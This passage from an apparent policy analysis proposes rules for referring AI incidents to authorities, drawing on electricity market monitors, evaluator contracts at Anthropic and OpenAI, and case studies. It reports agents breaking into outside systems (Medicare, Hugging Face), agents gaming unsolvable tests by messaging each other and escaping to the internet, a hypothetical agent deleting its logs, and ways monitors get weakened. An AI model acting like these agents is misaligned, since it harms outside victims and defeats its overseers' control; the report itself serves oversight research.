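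Congress could pass a law that gives monitors somewhere to send referrals. The FRONTIER Act is one bill on advanced AI, and Perez describes another from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither gives monitors a recipient unless it becomes law. Even then, the power to shut down a system would not be enough, because the agency would also need a reliable way to learn when to use it. Perez recommends giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop would be based on.

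Until such a law exists, an American monitor has to choose a recipient case by case. For a break-in, it could write to the Justice Department and California's Office of Emergency Services, and alert the EU's AI Office if the incident affected Europe. None of these bodies would have to respond. Unless a law protected the disclosure, the monitor would also need the company's permission to share confidential details, which it should get before starting work.

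## Outside evaluators at AI companies as monitors

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting in late 2026 are the closest thing AI has to market monitors. They work inside the company, see records that other outsiders never get, and cannot punish anyone. But a federal rule establishes the market monitor's role, while evaluators work under contracts that the company can decline to sign. There is also no public sign that any of these contracts requires an evaluator to refer problems to a public authority.

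### From promises to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

On September 18, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could report incidents. It also said nobody had yet set standards for what they should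 see or how they should report it.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

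UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October, so Faculty, the first evaluator Anthropic announced, was not in it.

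OpenAI took longer, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more of a contractor than a monitor.

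Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot due to start in early December. The table compares these two arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. The details of Apollo's access come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

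| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
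| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit | None announced | Employees whom OpenAI has authorized | No published results on internal-only models |

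Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but reasonably concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

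Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. An electricity market monitor, by contrast, has complete access to the grid operator's market databases. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence." But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at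 the same time.

By October 8 the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

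Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the companies' earlier demands, and Anthropic's reply stops short of denying them. The terms METR received a week later match the position Anthropic described. But a right to approve new evaluators' reports applies to the firms with the least experience of resisting a company and the most to lose if it drops them.

Some existing contracts are stricter. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in supplier contracts, and they do most suppliers little harm. But an evaluator's findings consist largely of information the company has not published. If "confidential" covers all of it, the company can block a report without objecting to its conclusions.

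OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessment that it released on September 22, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could exploit immediately, but much less for a finding that managers ignored a failed test, since there is nothing to patch.

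### Employees who talk to evaluators

In October, CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had broken the company's policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

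Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right, and the two accounts may overlap. An employee who sends an evaluator an internal test result could be helping with a safety assessment while also breaking a confidentiality policy. A contract could remove this conflict by defining what employees may tell evaluators without asking permission. Anthropic has moved partway toward this by encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

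Apollo's terms are more cautious. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it finds. If it has no access to the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI can refuse, and Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. This protects readers from rumors, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an inconvenient statement about itself can appear. A market monitor could include the engineer's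 account in a confidential referral, which doesn't require proof.

The engineer would also have to be brave, because under these terms she must either be on OpenAI's list or accept that OpenAI will learn of the conversation. Weeks earlier, two former colleagues said they had lost their jobs over such contact.

### Who pays, and what else evaluators depend on

METR has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the companies' money. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the July breach of Hugging Face. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Donors support METR instead, and CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months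 to August 2026, roughly five times its contributions for all of 2024.

Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the announcement described pooled or government funding as the better long-term arrangement. Accenture has a second conflict of interest because, since December 2025, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic that promotes Anthropic's products to other businesses (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A harsh report from Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales as well as its evaluation contract.

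On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture, evaluators published an open letter whose conditions would rule the deal out. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Some signatories work for organizations that compete with Accenture for this work, but that doesn't make the conditions wrong. FERC's ethics rules similarly forbid a market monitor from having a material affiliation with the traders it watches.

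Evaluators can refuse payment from AI companies, but their dependence on the companies for access is harder to remove, because without unreleased models they have very little to evaluate. METR has disclosed that receiving access and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies," according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR and its partner Redwood Research also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report on the July breach. They deserve credit for admitting this, but the pressure evidently affects even organizations that take no fee.

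The same dependence affects how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its test and ended up with four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate would change this.

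Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could pass the check while negotiating a salary with the company they are writing a report on. FERC's rule on market monitors' analysts who are looking for jobs handles that case better, and evaluators could adopt it now.

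Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot address a company's power to withhold access in future. His first article, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes a small group of people who move between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund evaluation. For example, a METR board member was a founding advisor to Transluce, and OpenAI chose both organizations. Because of these ties, agreement between two evaluators may provide less confirmation than it would if they were unconnected, though the ties do not show that anyone softened a report.

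In the electricity sector, Potomac Economics could keep criticizing MISO's transmission plans partly because it had other clients. If AI companies barred evaluation organizations from working for two of them at once, each evaluator would depend on a single company for access. Applying the limit only to individual staff would protect trade secrets with less harm to the evaluator's independence, but it would burden METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time employees and has already sent six of them to Anthropic.

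### Whether developers should choose their verifiers

Several proposals would replace these private deals with a licensing system. The government would set the safety results and license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to check whether developers achieve them. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets," in which developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball has argued for a related version, which he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

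Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators and agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and that a rule fixed today may be out of date next year. They expect private verifiers to write better standards and keep them current, because verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, follows this approach.

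*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Those organizations would then have a reason to be lenient in order to win more business. The essay instead proposes mandatory liability insurance, under which an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money.

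Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and supports licensing, agrees that verifiers could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. He thinks government oversight would prevent this, since a licensed verifier answers to the state as well as to the developer. Oversight helps with the worst cases, but verifiers still compete for developers' business, and competition improves them in the ways developers care about. If a state licenses five verifiers, and four would approve a company's safety plan while the fifth wants three more months of tests, the company can hire one of the four, and the licensing office would have no grounds to complain.

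The state could retain outside evaluators' expertise without letting developers choose their own verifiers. It could assign a verifier to each developer and pay it from a levy on all of them, which would also provide the pooled funding that Anthropic says it prefers. Insurance addresses the incentive differently. An insurer has good reason to study harms it would have to pay for, but less reason to study a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed its coverage, and it gains nothing by telling a regulator about a near miss.

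The debate over outside evaluators is mostly about who certifies a company as safe. A referral-only monitor doesn't certify anything, so a lenient one has less to offer a company. It can still protect a company by deciding that the evidence against it is not quite good enough to refer, so the choice of evaluator matters here too.

### Reporting to the board

FERC can impose its rules on grid operators because it approves their tariffs. No regulator approves an AI company's contract with its evaluator, so the evaluator can get the market monitor's protections only through negotiation or a new law. The right to report to the board is the easiest of these protections to negotiate.

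OpenAI will give Transluce's complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of management. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. A better contract would let an evaluator meet the committee regularly without executives present, so that it wouldn't signal a crisis by asking for a meeting.

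Reporting to the board gets an evaluator's finding past a manager who wants to suppress it, but doesn't help if the directors want to suppress it too. At MISO, a committee of the board refused to pay the monitor for further work on projects the board had approved. An AI company's directors may likewise have approved the release that an evaluator criticizes, and they don't have to answer to the public.

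### No altering of reports

A grid operator may not dictate its monitor's conclusions or change a finished report. AI companies could accept the same ban by contract, and Anthropic's practice has moved toward it. When METR reviewed the model Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Under the October terms, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval.

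The remaining problem is redaction, because removing a sentence can change a report as much as rewriting it. Suppose an evaluator writes that an agent tried to delete its own activity log in 30 of 100 tests, and that managers knew this two weeks before release. If the company strikes out the numbers and the date as confidential, readers learn only that the agent sometimes tried to delete its log, and the report is no longer alarming even though the company rewrote none of it.

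METR's terms limit redactions by naming the categories that Anthropic may redact and letting METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Transluce's terms are weaker because "other non-public information" could describe nearly everything it will see at OpenAI. Transluce may report that redactions affected its conclusions, so readers would know that something is missing but not how serious it is.

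Even a narrow exception for privileged information, like the one in METR's terms, needs a definition. A company that expects lawsuits can send much of its internal discussion through its lawyers, which would widen the exception without anyone renegotiating it. California already sued OpenAI in November over what the attorney general called a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

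### A duty to refer

A contract can allow or even require an evaluator to report to a public authority. The evaluator might agree to write to a named office within a few days of getting credible information that an AI system entered someone else's computers without permission, evaded the company's monitoring, or behaved in a way that contradicted the company's public statements. As with a market monitor, the evidence would have to justify an investigation but would not have to prove the case.

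Such a clause would be an improvement, because it would settle in advance that confidentiality does not cover these reports. But the duty would be weak, because only the two parties could enforce it, and a company is very unlikely to sue its evaluator for failing to report the company. A developer that disliked the clause could also hire an evaluator that didn't ask for it. Evaluators could resist this by adding the duty to AEF-1 and refusing to work without it, although organizations that accepted four days to test a major model may not be able to refuse for long.

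A statute would solve these problems. It could impose the same duty on every evaluator, protect those who report in good faith, and override contracts that forbid reporting. It could also require an authority to respond to reports, which no contract between two private parties can do. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But the examiners' main advantage is that, unlike METR, they work for the regulator, so they don't have to persuade anyone to receive their findings, and the bank cannot choose someone else.

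### Withholding dangerous details

FERC allows information about a design flaw to be limited to a few recipients only if wider knowledge could lead to exploitation, and the monitor must explain the restriction in writing. In most contracts between AI companies and outside evaluators, by contrast, the company requests the redactions, and its reasons can be commercial.

Copying FERC's approach would not require a new law. The company would give a written reason for each passage it wants removed, and the evaluator would decide whether a claim of exploitation is right. The board committee would receive the unredacted report and the company's reasons.

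Transluce's contract fails this test in one respect, because it bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, even harmless details. Companies run their newest systems internally before release, and an agent can break into another company's computers while it is still internal. The ban therefore keeps outsiders from seeing findings about the models they know least about. OpenAI could replace it with a ban on publishing details that reveal how to exploit or copy an unreleased model.

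The government is the only recipient for which a contract is not enough. OpenAI could agree to send the unredacted report to California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office, but it would want assurance that a rival or a journalist could not then obtain it through a public records request. Only legislation can guarantee that protection for evaluators' reports.

### Why evaluators should not have to stop

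The duty to desist is the rule that AI evaluators should not copy, though it would be simple to write into a contract. FERC can tell a monitor to stop because FERC's own investigators and analysts take over, and they can legally demand whatever the monitor could not see. If METR stopped work after reporting a problem at an American company, probably nobody with comparable skills and access would continue it.

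Evaluators also contribute most after the point where a market monitor would have to stop. The first credible evidence of a problem often takes little effort to find, such as a strange log entry or an angry email from the owner of a hacked server. It is harder to find out why the problem happened, whether training rewarded the behavior, and whether it happened elsewhere unnoticed. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying training conditions. In the July case, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps in the data. A duty to desist would have ended their work before the first visit, since everyone already knew that a breach had occurred.

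Much of evaluators' work isn't prompted by a single suspected violation. Apollo is asking whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their controls. On November 5, METR published a review of Anthropic's account of the risks of automating AI research, and NPR reports that the findings on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work led to calls for new regulation. These inquiries are more like a market monitor's study of a design flaw, which FERC allows the monitor to continue after a referral.

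A company could even use the referral duty to stop an inquiry it disliked. It could urge the evaluator to refer the matter early and then point out that the contract forbids further questions. The referral would go to an office with no duty to read it, and the people who understood the evidence would no longer be investigating.

Two reasons for the duty, protecting evidence and sparing the company a second set of interviews, still apply to part of an evaluator's work. An evaluator that suspects deliberate wrongdoing should therefore copy the technical records before it interviews employees. After a referral, it could suspend those interviews if the authority asked in writing, and continue testing the model. The evaluator could agree to this in a contract today, but an American authority would need a statute to require it, or to order the evaluator to continue over the company's objection.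 The EU already has part of that power, because the AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and can fine a company that refuses them access.

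## Monitors inside AI companies

Outside evaluators see only what an AI company agrees to show them. The company's own staff and software work with its models every day, so they usually have the first chance to notice when an agent does something it shouldn't. But they belong to the company that would have to explain the incident, which creates a conflict of interest. Internal market monitors at electricity grid operators have a similar conflict, but federal rules still require them to refer what they find to the regulator, while internal monitors at AI companies report mainly to their own colleagues.

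### Staff, software and other employees

AI companies have three kinds of internal monitor. Safety and compliance staff investigate incidents and check whether the company follows its own rules. Automated systems review what agents do and flag suspicious sessions. Other employees report problems they find in their work.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, sets out a voluntary procedure for safety staff. It covers behavior that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a possible case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. They put each case on one of three tracks:

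| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex cases, including some where OpenAI may have to notify a third party | No fixed time |

The breach of Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious cases therefore get the most time. The extra time is reasonable for publication, since a complex case takes longer to explain accurately. But a private warning to a victim or a regulator requires much less certainty, and in serious cases should have the shortest deadline.

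The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide whether a case needs further investigation. For now, only OpenAI employees decide whether outsiders hear about a case, but the company is working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an automated monitor that reviews an agent's whole session, which may last hours or days, because each step can look harmless even when the full sequence is not. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. OpenAI published no percentages, but it judged the missed actions to be minor.

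Alerting the user makes sense for stopping an agent quickly, but a company shouldn't rely on the user to start a referral. The user wants the task finished and may not know which acts the company has to report. Safety staff should get a copy of every serious alert, whatever the user decides.

Employees can notice things that software can't, such as a manager telling a team to ignore a failed test. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public safety policies of 11 AI developers. Four of them (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) explicitly describe ways to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Five don't mention any, and the other two are vague. Anthropic's staff can use an anonymous channel to report possible violations of its safety commitments, and xAI has a similar one for its risk management framework. The paper also cites research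 on AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

The review covers only published policies on monitoring models after release. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were mostly in training or testing, so even a company with a thorough policy for released products might have missed them.

### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence that internal monitoring makes a difference. They narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to 480 by keeping incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases. They used automated text analysis to look for signs that the organizations involved had followed nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the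 EU's data protection law and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

Organizations had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the other 456 to light. The two groups looked very different:

| Measure | Detected internally (24) | Detected externally (456) |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial compliance with the EU rule on monitoring products after release | 87.5% | 5.3% |
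| High or moderate alignment with the NIST framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

The 24 incidents don't show what share of failures companies catch. If companies had caught another 2,000 failures and fixed them quietly, none would have reached the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that organizations with internal monitoring may simply be better run.

The EU comparison is also partly circular. The compliance score depended partly on how an incident was detected, so an incident that a company detected itself was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The score also reflects signs of good practice in public reports more than legal compliance, because the EU's monitoring rule applies to high-risk systems, and most of the duties for those systems have not yet taken effect. The study better supports a narrower conclusion, that outsiders exposed nearly all of the AI failures in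 its sample of public cases.

### Two late disclosures

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model the task of researching public spending on medicines. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages:

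| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 89 |
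| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |

OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the breach, and only better monitoring, not a duty to refer, could have shortened that time. But OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it sent the email. A 72-hour reporting rule would have required it to write by August 15, 26 days before it did. In the meantime, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

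The Australian government lost time too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. Referrals need to go to someone who expects them and knows whom to call next.

The email also appears to have been wrong about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and the agency repeated this to its minister when it described the incident as "low impact." OpenAI's later account, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early referrals will contain errors like this, but requiring updates, as FERC does of market monitors, is a better response than delaying the referral.

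OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he also promised immediate notice of future breaches.

Anthropic's case is harder to assess. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest test, but the two dates don't show when Anthropic's staff discovered the break-ins. A 72-hour duty could have saved about three months if they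 knew in April, but almost no time if they found out in late July, in which case the failure was in detecting the break-ins.

A regulator therefore needs to know both when the incident happened and when somebody at the company first had evidence of it. The only dates on FERC's referral form are those of the violation. The European Commission's template for AI incidents also includes the date of detection, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

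### Why someone must check the alarms

Companies could notice incidents sooner by having software check every agent session, but most of the alarms would be false. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, and 10 of them contain an act the company must report. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and also flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, or one in a thousand. Fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real because reportable acts are so rare.

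Now suppose trained staff review the alarms and keep 18 of them, 8 real and 10 false:

| Stage | Cases | Real | False | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 1,009 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After staff review | 18 | 8 | 10 | 44% |

If the company forwarded every alarm, the authority would have to read 1,009 reports to find nine incidents. American investigators have the same trouble with banks' defensive filings. With 18 referrals, the authority could call the company about each one. More than half would still be false alarms, which is acceptable because a referral only has to justify an investigation.

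Some inquiry must therefore come before a referral. At 20 minutes per alarm, the review would take one person more than eight working weeks. The reviewer also dismisses one real incident, so two of the original ten never reach the authority. An outside evaluator could check a random sample of the dismissed alarms, but a sample of 100 would have only about a one in ten chance of including that incident. Sampling is more useful for catching reviewers who routinely dismiss serious alarms.

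### Where the inquiry should end

The reviewer has to establish only whether the agent did what it was flagged for, whether anyone authorized the action, and whether the agent affected an outside system or evaded the company's own controls. Once the logs provide credible evidence of a reportable act, the company should refer it to the regulator. The company doesn't yet need to know why the agent acted that way, whether training encouraged it, or which manager should have prevented it. In the Medicare case, records of an agent running commands on a government server without permission would have been enough for a referral.

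Without a deadline, a company could avoid a referral by continuing to investigate. The law could require the company to refer the case, or record why it hasn't, within 72 hours of a person first reviewing the alarm. New York's 72-hour limit will start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so the developer controls when it starts. The law would also need to limit how long an alarm can wait for review, or the company could delay the deadline by leaving alarms unread.

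Applying FERC's duty to desist to a company's whole response would be dangerous, because the company has to stop the agent, fix the weakness that let it out and help the victim, and nobody else can do this as quickly. But if the evidence suggests that managers hid the incident or ignored warnings, the company should leave interviews about this to the authority for a limited time, perhaps ten days. Otherwise, employees may all have heard the company's explanation before anyone independent questions them. The time limit would let the company go ahead with its own inquiry if the authority never replied.

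### What an internal monitor needs

The head of an internal monitoring team should be able to meet the board, or one of its committees, without executives present. California's electricity market monitor has this kind of access. The directors should see a list of the cases staff decided not to refer, because mistakes in those decisions are the easiest to miss.

The team also needs to be able to refer cases directly to the authority, without an executive's approval. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. That judgment may be defensible, but the company had an interest in reaching it.

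The authority should also be separate from the victim. Services Australia's security chief told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. A victim may have good reasons to want secrecy while it repairs a system, but it may also want to avoid embarrassment. A regulator could warn the victim immediately and decide separately when the public should know.

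Protection from dismissal matters because the monitor's job is to report its employer. The company could be required to get the board's consent before firing the head of the team, and to give the authority its reasons. That wouldn't protect an ordinary engineer who flags a problem, and two of the employees OpenAI fired in 2026 blamed their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators. Anonymous channels help, but if only four people worked on a test, a manager can probably guess which of them reported a problem. Engineers therefore need legal protection against retaliation even when the company knows their names.

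Staff can weaken an automated monitor by making it less sensitive. Suppose a change halves the false alarms in the example to 500 but also reduces the real incidents caught from 9 to 7. Reviewers would welcome the lighter workload, and nobody would notice the two extra misses, because a missed incident produces no alarm. OpenAI says it is tuning its monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening it, which is a reasonable aim. The company should record each such change and regularly test the detector on sessions with known violations.

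Finally, the company must preserve its logs. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August because it still had records of the agent's work in June. Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which it couldn't do if it had deleted its logs after six months. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators also need organizational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be running. Logs of customers' conversations raise privacy problems, so a company might delete those sooner than logs from its own tests, unless an alarm requires it to save them.

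### Whether companies would stop looking

A duty to refer could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to review old agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. The discovery led to a public apology, a parliamentary hearing and a government task force. A company that never looked would have avoided these consequences, at least for a while. If each discovery also brought a fine, managers would have another reason to keep fewer logs or make the detector less sensitive.

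This objection is strong against a law that only requires companies to report what they know, because such a law rewards them for not looking. It is much weaker if the law also sets minimum standards for monitoring, log retention and tests of the detector. American banks can't safely neglect their monitoring, because examiners check it. An AI authority would need inspectors too, or the embedded evaluators could do this job.

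The authority could also copy the aviation waiver for pilots and drop the fine for an accidental breach that the company found itself and referred on time. The company would still have to compensate the victim, and the authority would still penalize concealment. The authority should also limit how often a company can use the waiver. Otherwise, a company could let its agents break into other people's computers every month and report each case as an accident.

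Companies that don't look for incidents also risk having someone else find them. NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. But this risk is smallest for intrusions that are hard to notice. Services Australia began investigating the Medicare breach only after OpenAI's email, 12 weeks after the breach happened.

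Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He said this under considerable public pressure, so it is weak evidence of how companies would behave under such a law. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a broader duty would also give companies and the authority more work, which is a reason to limit it to serious acts and clear near misses.

An authority could check for the effect directly by requiring companies to report how many sessions they monitor and how many alarms those sessions trigger. If a company's alarms fell from 1,009 per million sessions to 300 soon after the law came into force, inspectors could ask whether its agents had improved or someone had changed the detector.

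## The Hugging Face breach worked through as a referral

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a useful test of these rules because public reports show fairly precisely what OpenAI knew and when. A monitor could have written a competent violation referral on July 20, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. A referral about OpenAI's weak test controls would have been more valuable, and a monitor could have sent it on July 5, six days before the attack.

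### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness to exploit. OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving each other messages on an internal service meant for downloading software, and used the same service to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

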